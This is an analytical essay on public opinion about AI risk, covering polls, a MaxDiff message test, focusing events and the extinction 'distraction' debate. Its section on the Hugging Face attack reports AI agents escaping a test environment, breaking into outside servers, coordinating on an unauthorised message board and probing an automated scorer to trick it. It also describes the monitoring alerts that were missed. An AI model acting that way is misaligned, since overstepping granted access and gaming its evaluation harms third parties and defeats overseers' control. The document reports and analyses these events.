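Part of the explanation is that people can be very worried about AI and still worry more about other things. Suppose a nurse rates her concern about AI at four out of five, and her concern about rent, hospital staffing and war at five each. AI is fourth on her list. A pollster who asks only about AI will learn that she is worried about it, but not that she would rather the government dealt with three other things first.

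People also tend to worry more about what AI will do to others than about what it will do to them. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete (up from 21% a year earlier). In October, 57% told ABC News' pollsters that AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. *Study Report* (Travis M.) describes a survey of 403 Americans for Clearer Thinking in October 2025, in which 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

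This gap probably makes AI less urgent for many people, but it can't be the whole explanation. War and climate change ranked above AI in Seismic's survey, and most people in the five countries were not living through a war, so people can evidently give priority to something that is happening mostly to others. War has images, victims and governments to blame, which may make it easier to prioritize.

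Many people also haven't made up their minds. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that AI isn't "very front of mind" for the general public. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of people say they are not sure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that when people were asked in February 2026 how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 19% were not sure and 27% expected the good and the bad to balance out. These people have little reason to make AI a top political priority.

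Even voters who care about AI may not see how to vote on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% thought she would have done about the same, more than in any other area (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The partisan gap was also the smallest of the eight, though 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better.

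People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a poll reported by Fox News, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rushing to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician can easily agree with the majority that wants caution and leave the oversight to somebody else.

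Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on AI risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in September. A clearer division could make the issue more salient by giving candidates a reason to talk about it and voters a choice. It could also break up the majorities in both parties that now support stricter rules.

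### What people think of the structural risks

Few pollsters ask about power concentration, erosion of oversight or loss of shared truth in those words, but several have asked about something similar. Clearer Thinking's participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), so the table gives each concern's rank by average rating. The other figures are percentages of American adults.

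| Structural risk | What people rated or answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Governments or other powerful bodies using AI for surveillance and control | 3rd of 16 concerns (Travis M.) |
| Power concentration | A few people, companies or governments gaining disproportionate control | 5th of 16 concerns (Travis M.) |
| Erosion of oversight | People ceding more and more control to AI | 7th of 16 concerns (Travis M.) |
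| Erosion of oversight | High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% (ABC News) |
| Erosion of oversight | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% (Pew Research Center) |
| Loss of shared truth | AI-made misinformation, including deepfakes | 1st of 16 concerns (Travis M.) |
| Loss of shared truth | A negative impact on the accuracy of online news and information | 51% (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |

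People do worry about these risks when someone mentions them. In Clearer Thinking's survey, power concentration ranked just below job losses and well above superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), which was 13th. Many people also seem to have an idea of who would gain. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a YouGov poll for the *Economist* in which people expected high earners and technology giants to benefit and thought low-paid workers were at risk. If structural risks have little political force, the reason is more likely to be low salience or the lack of a clear target than a lack of concern.

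That conclusion needs some caution, because the questions only approximate the risks. Someone may expect AI to make online news less accurate but trust most people to spot the fakes, and so not think that society will lose its common facts. Someone who lacks confidence in the government's regulation of AI may have distrusted the government for years. The eight in ten who want AI "under human control" might be thinking of officials who can overrule a program, or of a rogue AI that nobody can switch off.

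High ratings for a particular risk may also reflect a general dislike of AI. Travis M. found that participants who worried about one risk on the list tended to worry about the rest, and that a single underlying factor, something like overall unease, accounted for about half of the variation in answers. A participant who gave power concentration a four may have thought carefully about monopolies or may have given nearly every risk a four. Clearer Thinking also recruited its 403 participants through its own online platform. Many of the averages were too close together to rank reliably, but the top three concerns (misinformation, scams and authoritarian control) stood clearly above nearly all the others.

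People seem less alarmed about AI in government services than in most other areas of life, although oversight is most likely to erode there. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in spring how AI would affect seven areas, 31% expected it to make government services less effective or otherwise affect them badly, and 24% expected a positive effect. Only medical research had a better balance of positive to negative answers. Government services are where an official may no longer be able to explain a decision, but a question about effectiveness is more likely to make people think of waiting times.

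More explanation might not help much. Half of Clearer Thinking's participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, too little to distinguish from zero. With about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The descriptions also varied in quality. The one for power concentration used the vivid image of the reader commanding a billion obedient workers, but it mentioned AI companies only in general terms and described no decision that someone could reverse.

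### What experts put first

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also disagreed about priorities. Besides rating how severe the risks were, they each chose the three they were most concerned about, from a list of 24. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8%
- power centralisation: 23.5%
- disinformation and influence: 22.1%
- loss of consensus reality: 21.6%
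- dangerous capabilities: 21.6%

If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Experts chose power centralisation and loss of consensus reality (much the same as loss of shared truth) nearly twice as often as that, but more than three quarters of them left each one out. The length of the list partly explains this. An expert worried about truth and trust had to decide whether to use one choice or two on disinformation and loss of consensus reality.

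Even experts ranked the risks differently depending on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth when they chose their top concerns and 20th when they rated severity. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose any of the 24 as a top concern, so Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more salient to people outside the relevant field.

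These percentages aren't comparable with the public's ratings, because choosing three risks is much stricter than rating each one separately. Still, people who study AI for a living also rate many risks as severe and then disagree about which to put first. This is evidence against the idea that structural risks drop off the political agenda because the public is ignorant.

### A contest between 18 messages

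In October 2025, Seismic worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to test which worries about AI might be most useful to campaigners. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues report the results from 1,063 Americans, who said which messages would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

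The researchers used *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the best and the worst. This method reveals preferences even among people who would give every message four stars out of five.

To see how the scoring works, suppose that a message about school chatbots appears 300 times across all respondents. They pick it as the best of the four 120 times, as the worst 60 times, and as neither 120 times. A simple score is the number of best choices minus the number of worst choices, divided by the number of appearances:

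(120 − 60) / 300 = 0.20

A message would score 1 if people always picked it as best, −1 if they always picked it as worst, and 0 if they picked it as best and worst equally often.

The jobs messages had the highest average, followed by those about children, which did well most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and existential risk rose to fourth place among those aged 18 to 24.

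Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their data supports only the narrower claim that it was less effective than the other five themes. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the points cancel out, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are excellent. The scores could have been the same if every respondent would have signed a petition after reading any of the messages, or if even the top-scoring message had no effect on anyone.

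MaxDiff also requires respondents to choose between themes, whereas in real life someone can sign one petition about jobs and another about extinction. Researchers in Zurich ran an experiment on a separate question, whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about nearer harms.

### How much depends on the wording

With only three messages on each theme, one badly written message can distort the average. This seems to have happened with mental health. One message described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. They may have been reacting to the message's confessional style rather than its subject.

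The researchers kept the messages similar in length and compared several ways of presenting each theme. They concluded that the theme mattered more than the presentation. That may be right, since the themes of jobs and children both did well across different messages. But to separate a theme from its wording, they would need many more messages on each theme, preferably by writers who didn't know what result to expect.

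Inequality, the theme closest to power concentration, did poorly, but other surveys give reasons to doubt that campaigners should therefore avoid both. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked power concentration 5th and inequality 11th, although they read similar definitions of the two. Conservatives in that survey were somewhat less concerned about inequality, but conservatism had no comparable link to concern about concentrated power. ABC News' pollsters found a similar divide over inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk that AI would increase it.

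"Inequality" may remind people of familiar arguments about taxes and welfare. A message about a few companies that nobody can hold in check might appeal to people who dislike those arguments, including conservatives who distrust large institutions. This is a guess, because none of the themes tested was power concentration, and the test offers only weak, indirect evidence about it. The test provides no evidence about how messages on the other two structural risks, the erosion of oversight and the loss of shared truth, would have done, because no theme covered them.

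The researchers also had a stake in the result. They openly argue for mobilising the public, and two of the four worked for the foundation that had already been promoting jobs and relationships as themes. But they also write that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they would probably have been glad if the same warnings had worked on everyone else. This makes their result for existential risk somewhat more believable.

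### From a preferred message to a policy

Respondents in the test only predicted what would make them act, without having to sign anything or contact anyone, and people are not always good at predicting this. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that measures of behaviour, such as donations and membership of campaign groups, would be stronger evidence of lasting interest.

Their own focus groups show why the winning theme might not turn worry into political demand. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They had noticed a harm and found its cause, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign about jobs would therefore have to show people a decision by an employer or a legislature that could have gone the other way, as well as remind them that they might lose their jobs.

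Harm to children may be a better theme than job loss in this respect, because few people would expect the victim to solve the problem, as they might expect a worker to retrain. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, as examples of the worst that could happen. Such cases also involve a specific product and the company that made it.

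Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over these nearer harms will also lead to protection against larger ones. They compare AI to the environment, where concerns as different as dirty air and vanishing species eventually joined one political agenda. After a chatbot death, for example, a legislature might require companies to test products before release, allow independent audits, protect whistleblowers and accept liability for harm. Inspectors and auditors appointed under such a law could later look for more dangerous failures.

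The hope is reasonable, but the paper has no evidence that AI policy will follow this path, and it describes the comparison with the environment as a heuristic, not a prediction. It also warns that campaigns might stop at parental controls or age limits. How much a popular theme helps reduce the structural risks depends on which remedies its supporters demand. A requirement for independent audits could help outsiders check what a company is doing. An age limit might protect some teenagers, but it wouldn't help an adult when a program stops their benefits and their caseworker can't explain why.

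## What happens when an event names a company

Campaigners can't choose when a death or an accident will happen, but one may provide much of what their chosen theme lacks, such as a victim, a date and a company that has to answer reporters' questions. Several such events involved AI between 2024 and 2026, and they had very different effects.

### What an event has to supply

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how problems get onto the US government's agenda. He found that change is most likely when officials recognise a problem at the same time as specialists have a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can bring a problem to officials' attention, but Kingdon thought the attention would rarely last unless the disaster confirmed something people already suspected or similar disasters followed.

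Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined such events more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). His *focusing event* is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and companies lose the chance they often have to prepare an explanation before outsiders know of the problem.

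Birkland found that the effect of a disaster depends heavily on who is organised to use it. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups already had members, lawyers and proposals. Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year, after failing to agree on one for more than a decade. Hurricanes often did far more damage, but no comparable movement demanded new policies on them, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

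Most events lead to no major law. The economist Anthony Downs suggested in 1972 that public alarm often turns into enthusiasm for a solution, and then into boredom or discouragement once people see how much the solution would require. By then something else is usually in the news. Attention can also fade because a company fixes the particular fault, or because investigators can't agree on a cause.

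### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. His death became national news in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company had made its characters seem like real people and offered them to minors without adequate safeguards.

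Garcia told what Stone calls an inadvertent causal story, in which people deliberately built a product but did not intend the result. She didn't have to show that anyone wanted to hurt her son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to make users emotionally dependent and cut safety testing short to release a model ahead of Google. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the product.

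Searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing at that point. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that Raine's death was easy to remember and relate to. Parents fear losing a child, and most adults remember feeling alienated as teenagers.

That explanation is plausible, but it would apply to Setzer too. News organisations covered his mother's lawsuit widely in October 2024, but the researchers found no similar rise in searches then. Perhaps Raine's case had more effect because far more people used ChatGPT than Character.AI. It also came after other cases, so it was harder to dismiss as a freak occurrence, which fits Kingdon's view that events gain force when they accumulate. Or some people may have looked up AI regulation because reporters revealed in the same week that technology investors were putting more than $100 million into a political campaign against strict AI laws.

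California lawmakers already had a proposal when attention rose. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and Garcia had campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many such chatbots.

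The companies changed their products as well. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October, Character.AI announced it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry by then, so Garcia's case was only part of the pressure.

The lawsuits were about teenagers and missing safeguards, so politicians and companies added safeguards for teenagers. They did much less about the competition that, according to the Raine family, had led OpenAI to rush its testing.

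### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed parts of OpenAI's own network, systems belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account on a third service.

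The immediate damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. But Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before it did:

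- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found agents on the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after heavy activity by the agents had caused an outage. It made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity tests.
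- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been the target of an unusually automated attack. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were the attackers. It told the public the next day.

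OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company also said that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. This resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, because different people each had part of the evidence. But Thompson would probably still ask who was responsible, because somebody had decided which tests to monitor and who should hear about an alert.

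### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent about 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. They also concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This corrected early reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

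That finding makes the incident look more like the specification gaming that Shah and colleagues describe than like a robot uprising. The agents pursued a score that people had chosen, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar workarounds. In the British YouGov poll after that summer's incidents, most people blamed the company that built the system.

The missed warnings come from OpenAI's own report. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) presents them among the findings of the outside investigation, but the investigators couldn't have checked the earliest one, from late May. Jackson and Ford write that OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Forlini gives an even shorter one, from 7 to 13 July. The evidence that OpenAI could have acted much sooner therefore depends largely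 on the company's own admission.

The investigation had other limits. Three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts. To help read them, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. METR nevertheless praised OpenAI for sharing the transcripts and called this "an excellent precedent". Both the praise and the concern about these limits seem fair, because OpenAI disclosed a great deal that embarrassed it but also decided who would investigate and what they would see.

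### Demands without a change in opinion

The incident quickly led to specific demands. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation, as MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

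There is little sign that the wider public reacted. The same pollster asked Americans about AI before and after the disclosure:

| Answer | 29 May to 1 June | 25 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 63% |
| AI is advancing at about the right pace | 22% | 24% |
| Do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% | 73% |
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 7% | 11% |

The earlier figures come from The Economist/YouGov (2026), with 1,604 respondents, and the later ones from YouGov (2026), with 1,559. Chance could easily produce a change of two points. The small rise in trust is the opposite of what one would expect after an AI system had attacked a company. Among Republicans, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly even fell, from 66% in the earlier poll, as YouGov (2026) reported at the time, to 56%. Each sample included only a few hundred Republicans,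 so that drop may also be partly chance.

Two other polls, with somewhat different questions, measured the share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too quickly. It was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in the AP-NORC survey that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October. The share barely changed in those eight months, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models.

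The incident may still have had an effect. Neither summer poll seems to have included a question about it, and the later one took place less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Someone who already thought AI was advancing too quickly could have become much more worried, or started to blame OpenAI, without changing her answer.

Birkland's definition suggests a reason for a muted reaction. The public learned of the event in stages rather than all on one day. Hugging Face described an attack by an unknown party, OpenAI identified the attacker five days later, and the details came out over the following month. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* argued that people had little basis for an informed opinion because so much was still hidden or hard to interpret. News coverage was dramatic enough. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a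 warning shot* (2026) described the disclosure as "terrifying".

### When people heard the whole story

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk that summer. It used *dial tests*, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show which passages they like or dislike. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and ran a second round on 13 and 20 August.

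In the first round of Engagious' dial tests, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer thought catastrophe was far-fetched, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the attack before the session.

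That last detail helps explain the polls. An event can't persuade members of the public who never hear about it, but the focus group participants heard a clear account from beginning to end, with the company named. OpenAI had disclosed the attack a week before the first round, so the main change for these participants was hearing the script.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the story. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had not been very persuasive, and argued that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. A listener who has just agreed with one passage may be more receptive to the next. Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores, and focus groups are normally too small to represent the public. The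 firm was also looking for a persuasive case for regulation. Its results are a good reason to run a larger experiment with two scripts that differ only in whether they include the Hugging Face story.

Even if the story was as persuasive as Engagious believes, it may not have created much new demand for regulation. Participants in the first round already supported the six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included an emergency "kill switch" and a requirement that AI companies report incidents. In the second round, conservatives still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. The attack seems to have made a danger believable to people who already wanted rules for other reasons.

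It also reminded participants of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the new script mentioned Hollywood. These comparisons could help people picture the threat while drawing their attention away from the staff who let the test continue. By the autumn, prominent politicians and executives were openly debating whether AI could cause human extinction, which made it even easier to think of the attack as a step towards a machine takeover.

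### A week of outages

In November 2026, far more people experienced a series of technology failures firsthand. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stoppage in 25 years. By 17 November, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had all had failures too.

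These events had several qualities of a good focusing event: they were sudden, they disrupted ordinary life, and officials learned of them at about the same time as the public. Some people suspected AI. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) raised the suspicion in its headline, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that social media was full of confusion, jokes and conspiracy theories. Nobody seems to have measured how many people blamed AI.

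The government and most of the companies said they had found no sign that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix and said that AI agents were not involved. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. In a separate incident that month, hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

AI may have had an indirect role at the NSA. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart afterwards, including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". If Clayton was right, AI indirectly contributed to the failure, but a person who wanted to object would struggle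 to say which step was wrong, since finding the flaws and fixing them were both sensible.

A specific organisation could answer for each outage. A traveller stuck in Chicago could blame the FAA for an unreliable network, and a bank customer could blame JPMorgan Chase. Once they treated the outages as one event caused by AI, they no longer had an organisation to blame. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that seeing the failures together gave people "a sense of helplessness". This resembles the resignation Gamson observed in people who blamed impersonal forces.

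### The links each event supplied

| Link | Chatbot deaths | Attack on Hugging Face | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a harm | Yes: two teenagers whose names became widely known | Mostly among specialists and officials | Yes: grounded flights and missing email |
| Finding a cause | Disputed, with the conversations as evidence | Yes: OpenAI confirmed it | Several separate faults, with AI at most an indirect cause |
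| Holding someone responsible | Character.AI, Google and OpenAI | OpenAI | Each operator for its own failure, but nobody for all of them |
| Identifying a decision | Offering chatbots to teenagers without enough safeguards | Letting a test continue after an alert | Particular updates, but no clear decision about AI |
| Demanding a remedy | Damages, age limits and new safeguards | An independent investigation and stricter rules | Repairs, but no clear demand of AI companies |

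The deaths had the most complete chain, even though the companies contested the cause. The attack on Hugging Face had stronger evidence of cause and responsibility, but it lacked public attention and an injured person newspapers could photograph. The outages got plenty of attention, but there was no AI company to blame. Attention and attribution both seem to matter, and neither seems to make up for a lack of the other. Three events can't settle the question, especially because the chatbot cases also had grieving parents willing to testify and a bill already before a legislature.

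The outages did show one structural condition, people's dependence on a few technology providers. That dependence is related to power concentration, but relying on Microsoft's email differs from being unable to check Microsoft's power, and the dependence existed long before modern AI. None of the events did much to show the loss of shared truth.

The erosion of oversight was clearest after the Hugging Face attack. Booth reports that new laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. These laws therefore did not require OpenAI to tell the public about the attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the legislature's original version would have required disclosure, and that the final version did not because of lobbying by OpenAI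 and others.

This lets critics of weak oversight point to a specific threshold, the legislators and governors who accepted it, and an incident that fell below it. But anyone would have had to follow the story well past the attack to learn this, and most people in Engagious' focus groups had not even heard of it.

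## Whether fear of rogue AI crowds out structural concerns

Policy details such as reporting thresholds compete for attention with the possibility that AI will kill everyone. Many critics of the AI industry say that warnings about rogue AI and human extinction distract people from what companies are doing now. This *distraction argument* is several years old, but it became much more prominent in September 2026, when extinction warnings entered mainstream politics.

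### The distraction argument

The argument has three steps. First, people, newspapers and legislatures can attend to only so many problems, so attention to extinction leaves less for everything else. Second, stories about rogue AI lead people to blame the machine. Third, because the machine is blamed and the disaster is still to come, companies face fewer questions about decisions they have already made, such as which safeguards to leave out. Any of these steps could be wrong. Extinction might get more attention without other subjects getting less, and people might fear a machine but still blame its maker.

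Part of the worry is that extinction makes a good story. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid scenarios in popular books on superintelligence make it "a very easy thing to talk about", though that doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

The dispute became heated in 2023, when AI executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the main objections. An editorial in *Nature* complained that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race to develop AI and let a small group of technologists dominate the debate on regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw such talk as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems, such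 as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender objected that too much AI research came from corporate labs or from academics with industry funding.

Critics in 2026 could point to more recent decisions. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that executives were warning of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, came closest to addressing the erosion of oversight, arguing that the press's obsession with doomsday overshadowed the deadlier problem that America's public interest regulators no longer functioned.

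### What the Zurich experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first step of the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

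Most participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. Some groups read that AI threatened humanity's existence, some read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

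Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
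|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to allow for chance findings. After this adjustment, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The headlines made extinction seem more plausible, and may also have made people slightly more worried about present harms.

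The only sign of distraction is the second study's fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Participants also considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately stop a person from caring about bias or jobs, but it can't show what happens when people or institutions have to choose between concerns. Participants could rate every harm highly, whereas editors, committees and donors have limited space, time and money. Participants also saw the headlines once, not every day for a month. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals,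 but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, regulation and political agendas.

The present harms in the experiments were also mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, which people already recognise as problems. Misinformation is related to the loss of shared truth, but no headline was about officials who can no longer check a program's decisions. A concern that most people have never heard of could be easier to crowd out than one they already hold.

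So far there is little sign that fear of a machine makes people excuse the company behind it. When Hou and colleagues had people read articles warning of catastrophe, the articles made little difference to how they ranked the responsibility of users and developers. In YouGov's British poll after the summer's break-ins, most people blamed the company behind the system. Neither study is a full test.

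### An hour of argument

Headlines persuade people only weakly, and a longer argument can have a larger effect. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was,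 because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of those surveyed agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who helped write the study. It is still reasonable evidence that argument can change interested newcomers' views in about an hour. It can't show whether they became less concerned about anything else, because the survey had no questions about other AI risks.

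### How extinction became a political subject

In September 2026, a much larger audience heard the same warning. Washington was already nervous after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that month to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the country had strict safety rules.

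On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

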